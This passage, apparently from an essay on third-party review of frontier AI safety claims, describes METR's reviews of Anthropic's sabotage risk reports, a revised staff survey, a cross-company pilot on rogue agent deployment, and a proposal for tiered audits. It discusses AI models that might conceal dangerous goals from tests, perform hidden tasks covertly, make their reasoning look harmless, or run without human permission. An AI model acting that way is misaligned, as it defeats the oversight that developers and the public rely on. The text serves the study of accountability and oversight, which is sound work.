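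One checklist item concerned whether training had put pressure on the model to make its reasoning look harmless. Models such as Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic checks this text for signs of bad intentions, so such pressure would make the text weaker evidence. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. A reviewer with only the published report could hardly have discovered this, and the people who gave the first answer apparently didn't know it either.

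METR could not directly verify some of what it learned, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much computing effort separated one model from the next. An early version of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in the meantime. METR agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic largely agreed with METR's criticisms but did not endorse every one, and it published its report without settling the remaining disagreements.

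#### The review of Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The review took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March. METR asked more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic revised its report after reading a first draft of the review. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic answered.

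Some of Anthropic's private answers to METR explained how it had produced its evidence. The company had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for ones that might reward power-seeking. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of the tasks. People had then done a basic check of those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest, which removed much of METR's concern. A reader told only about the scan would have had no reason to ask about the 4 per cent.

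In another answer to METR, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in an experiment that measured how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden task without attracting attention. Anthropic said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments, which it had not asked about.

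METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It accepted three of the four general claims supporting that conclusion, but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. Many of those tests used scenarios that the model might recognise as artificial, and METR wanted Anthropic to investigate how often this happened and how much it changed the results. METR also recommended using several different models for important checks such as the scan, with people verifying the results.

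### A staff survey with five changed answers

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software and tools.

The original answers had been less reassuring. Three people had said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these people, and all five changed their answers. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, but could not tell how much without a fuller description of it.

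Anthropic may have had a good reason to ask the five again, since some of them could have misunderstood the question. But some of the other 11, who gave the answers the company needed, could have misunderstood it too. Following up only on unwelcome answers corrects mistakes in only one direction, as when the alert team repeated only the slow runs. Anthropic could also have asked a few of the 11 to explain their answers, or had somebody outside the project ask the questions. The original answers were in another document Anthropic had published, so in this case a reader could find the discrepancy without private access.

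In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's next risk report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. This time, METR did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way the questions were framed, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it could automate the work completely.

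METR still accepted the conclusion, but it relied on other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model was incapable of such research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in any of them. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. A signature on the cover would have hidden the difference between agreeing that the risk is low and agreeing that the report shows it.

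The substitute evidence also needs some scrutiny. In March, METR wrote that it was more confident partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is an argument from service experience, so the questions EUROCONTROL asks about service records apply. Weeks of public use would probably reveal a model that often did serious damage in ordinary work. They are weaker evidence about sabotage of safety research inside Anthropic, which the public might not hear about for a long time, if ever.

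A developer also gets this kind of evidence only after releasing the model. The evidence does not help the developer decide whether to release the next model, and a favourable review of one model does not carry over to a stronger one. In the updated version of the May review, METR (2026) warns that neither Anthropic's argument nor METR's own assessment applies to Claude Mythos Preview.

### Who can change or stop a review

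In both sabotage reviews, METR compared Anthropic's full report with the public version. It considered whether the stated reasons for each redaction were true, whether they justified the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text affected any of METR's disagreements. The report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property, but METR found that one of those four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR found all five reasonable on balance, but thought Anthropic could have published some information from one passage with little downside. This gives the public an outside assessment of the redactions, which is useful even though readers can't check METR's judgement.

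Anthropic could also examine METR's text before publication under their nondisclosure agreement. In 2025, they had an informal understanding that Anthropic would do this only to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes. In the review of Opus 4.6, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. For that review, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to remove from future agreements.

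A veto makes a favourable review less informative, because an unfavourable one might never have appeared. This is less of a problem here because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review had followed. METR also published its criticism in May, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates unfavourable reviews, but METR still agreed with the company's conclusion. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would react to a reviewer who found the risk was high.

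For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation highly robust.

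The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response, but the companies had no right to approve it. They could, however, remove or anonymise confidential information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Any company could also withdraw without public notice before it approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because its results looked bad, the published report could have looked the same. Leaving out whole companies creates the same problem as leaving out test runs. METR could fix this by announcing the participants at the start, though fewer might then join.

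METR's work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the design of the exercise and individual decisions. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Paying METR from a central fund would not remove this dependence, because METR would still need the companies' consent for access.

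The table compares these arrangements with the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose.

| Review | How it starts | Access to non-public material | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's safety case (2026) | An outside team picks a published case | A clarification of the main claim | Can comment on a draft |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (2025) | Anthropic asks METR to comment publicly | Full report, internal critique, sample data, checklist answers, one structured interview | Can check the text for confidential information |
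| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Anthropic sends METR a draft | Full report, draft internal critique, answers to more than two dozen questions | Can redact or veto the review |
| Four companies (February to March 2026) | The companies agree to join METR's pilot | Best internal models with unedited reasoning; information on their use and monitoring | Can withdraw silently or remove its own information, but can't veto the report |
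| Proposed frontier AI audit | Standard terms stop the company from shopping for a favourable auditor | Depends on the level of assurance; may include model internals, records and staff interviews | Can correct factual errors and publish a redacted version |

The table has no column for payment because METR does not say in either of its two sabotage reviews who paid for the work. Readers would need another source to assess METR's financial independence. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships.

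### A proposal for regular audits

Brundage and colleagues want such reviews to become routine. They define frontier AI auditing as a process in which a third party rigorously verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep, secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how it protects its data and how it makes decisions about safety. The audits would be much broader than a sabotage review, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, information security, and social effects such as addiction.

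The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much the auditor had to take on trust:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly speak about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives auditors more non-public information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
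- AAL-3 takes fewer assumptions for granted. It is not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.
- AAL-4 would let auditors rule out deception by the company on any matter that affects their conclusions. It is not yet feasible either.

The levels are useful because "audited" can otherwise mean many different things. They resemble the grades of independence in IEC 61508, but they are based on how much the auditor could examine rather than which organisation she works for. QinetiQ, for example, probably could not have claimed even AAL-2 for its review of the Nimrod's safety case.

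To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues also propose standard terms of engagement and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They call for urgent work on how to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. The Gujarat experiment supports this priority, although other people also repeated the auditors' measurements there. To ensure competence, audit firms could form consortia when none has all the skills required, and an accreditation programme would issue certificates for different specialities. Another body would check the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for financial auditors in the United States.

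#### Cost and speed

The team that reviewed DeepMind needed four person-months for one round of comments on one published paper. An audit of a whole company would take far longer. A full-time team of six could have done the same work in about three weeks, the same time METR spent on Opus 4.6, but a company racing to release its next model may see three weeks as a serious delay. DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors within four months, so a part-time review lasting three months would have finished when the case had little time left.

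Brundage and colleagues propose reducing the repetition by examining things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, in periodic deep audits. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an additional review, and software would continuously monitor things that change quickly. Each finding would come with the conditions under which it remains valid. This would be cheaper than starting afresh for every model, though part of the saving would depend on monitoring software that itself needs checking.

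#### Secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to protect their training methods and security arrangements. Under the proposal, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise material that nobody outside may see. Reading documents on site is common in other industries. Using an AI summary adds an item to the backing argument, because the auditor has to know whether the summary left out anything important. If the company supplied both the documents and the model that summarised them, the auditor would still have to trust the company a good deal.

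Secrecy also limits what the public gains from outside review. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR marked some issues as resolved by private correspondence, and readers have to trust that the answers were good. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers at least disclose what kind of evidence they have withheld and which claim it supports. Outsiders could then see how much of the argument depends on the withheld evidence.

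#### Scarce expertise

Few people understand both how companies train frontier models and how to review safety evidence. Many who do have worked for a developer, so a long waiting period between developer and auditor jobs would exclude them while their knowledge was most current. But if the period were short, an auditor could hope for a job at the company whose evidence she is judging. The right length depends on how quickly the knowledge goes out of date, probably within months for some technical subjects and much more slowly for skill in reviewing arguments.

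The proposal's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which already assess frontier models, and of UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but their employers might gain work if audits became standard. The proposed body overseeing the auditors could limit this conflict of interest if other people ran it, but it would have to be more sceptical than UKAS was in the Grenfell case.

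An accreditation examiner could adapt the practice case with planted faults to AI, for example by counting a missing survey answer as a "no". Candidates would need the raw data as well as the report to find this error.
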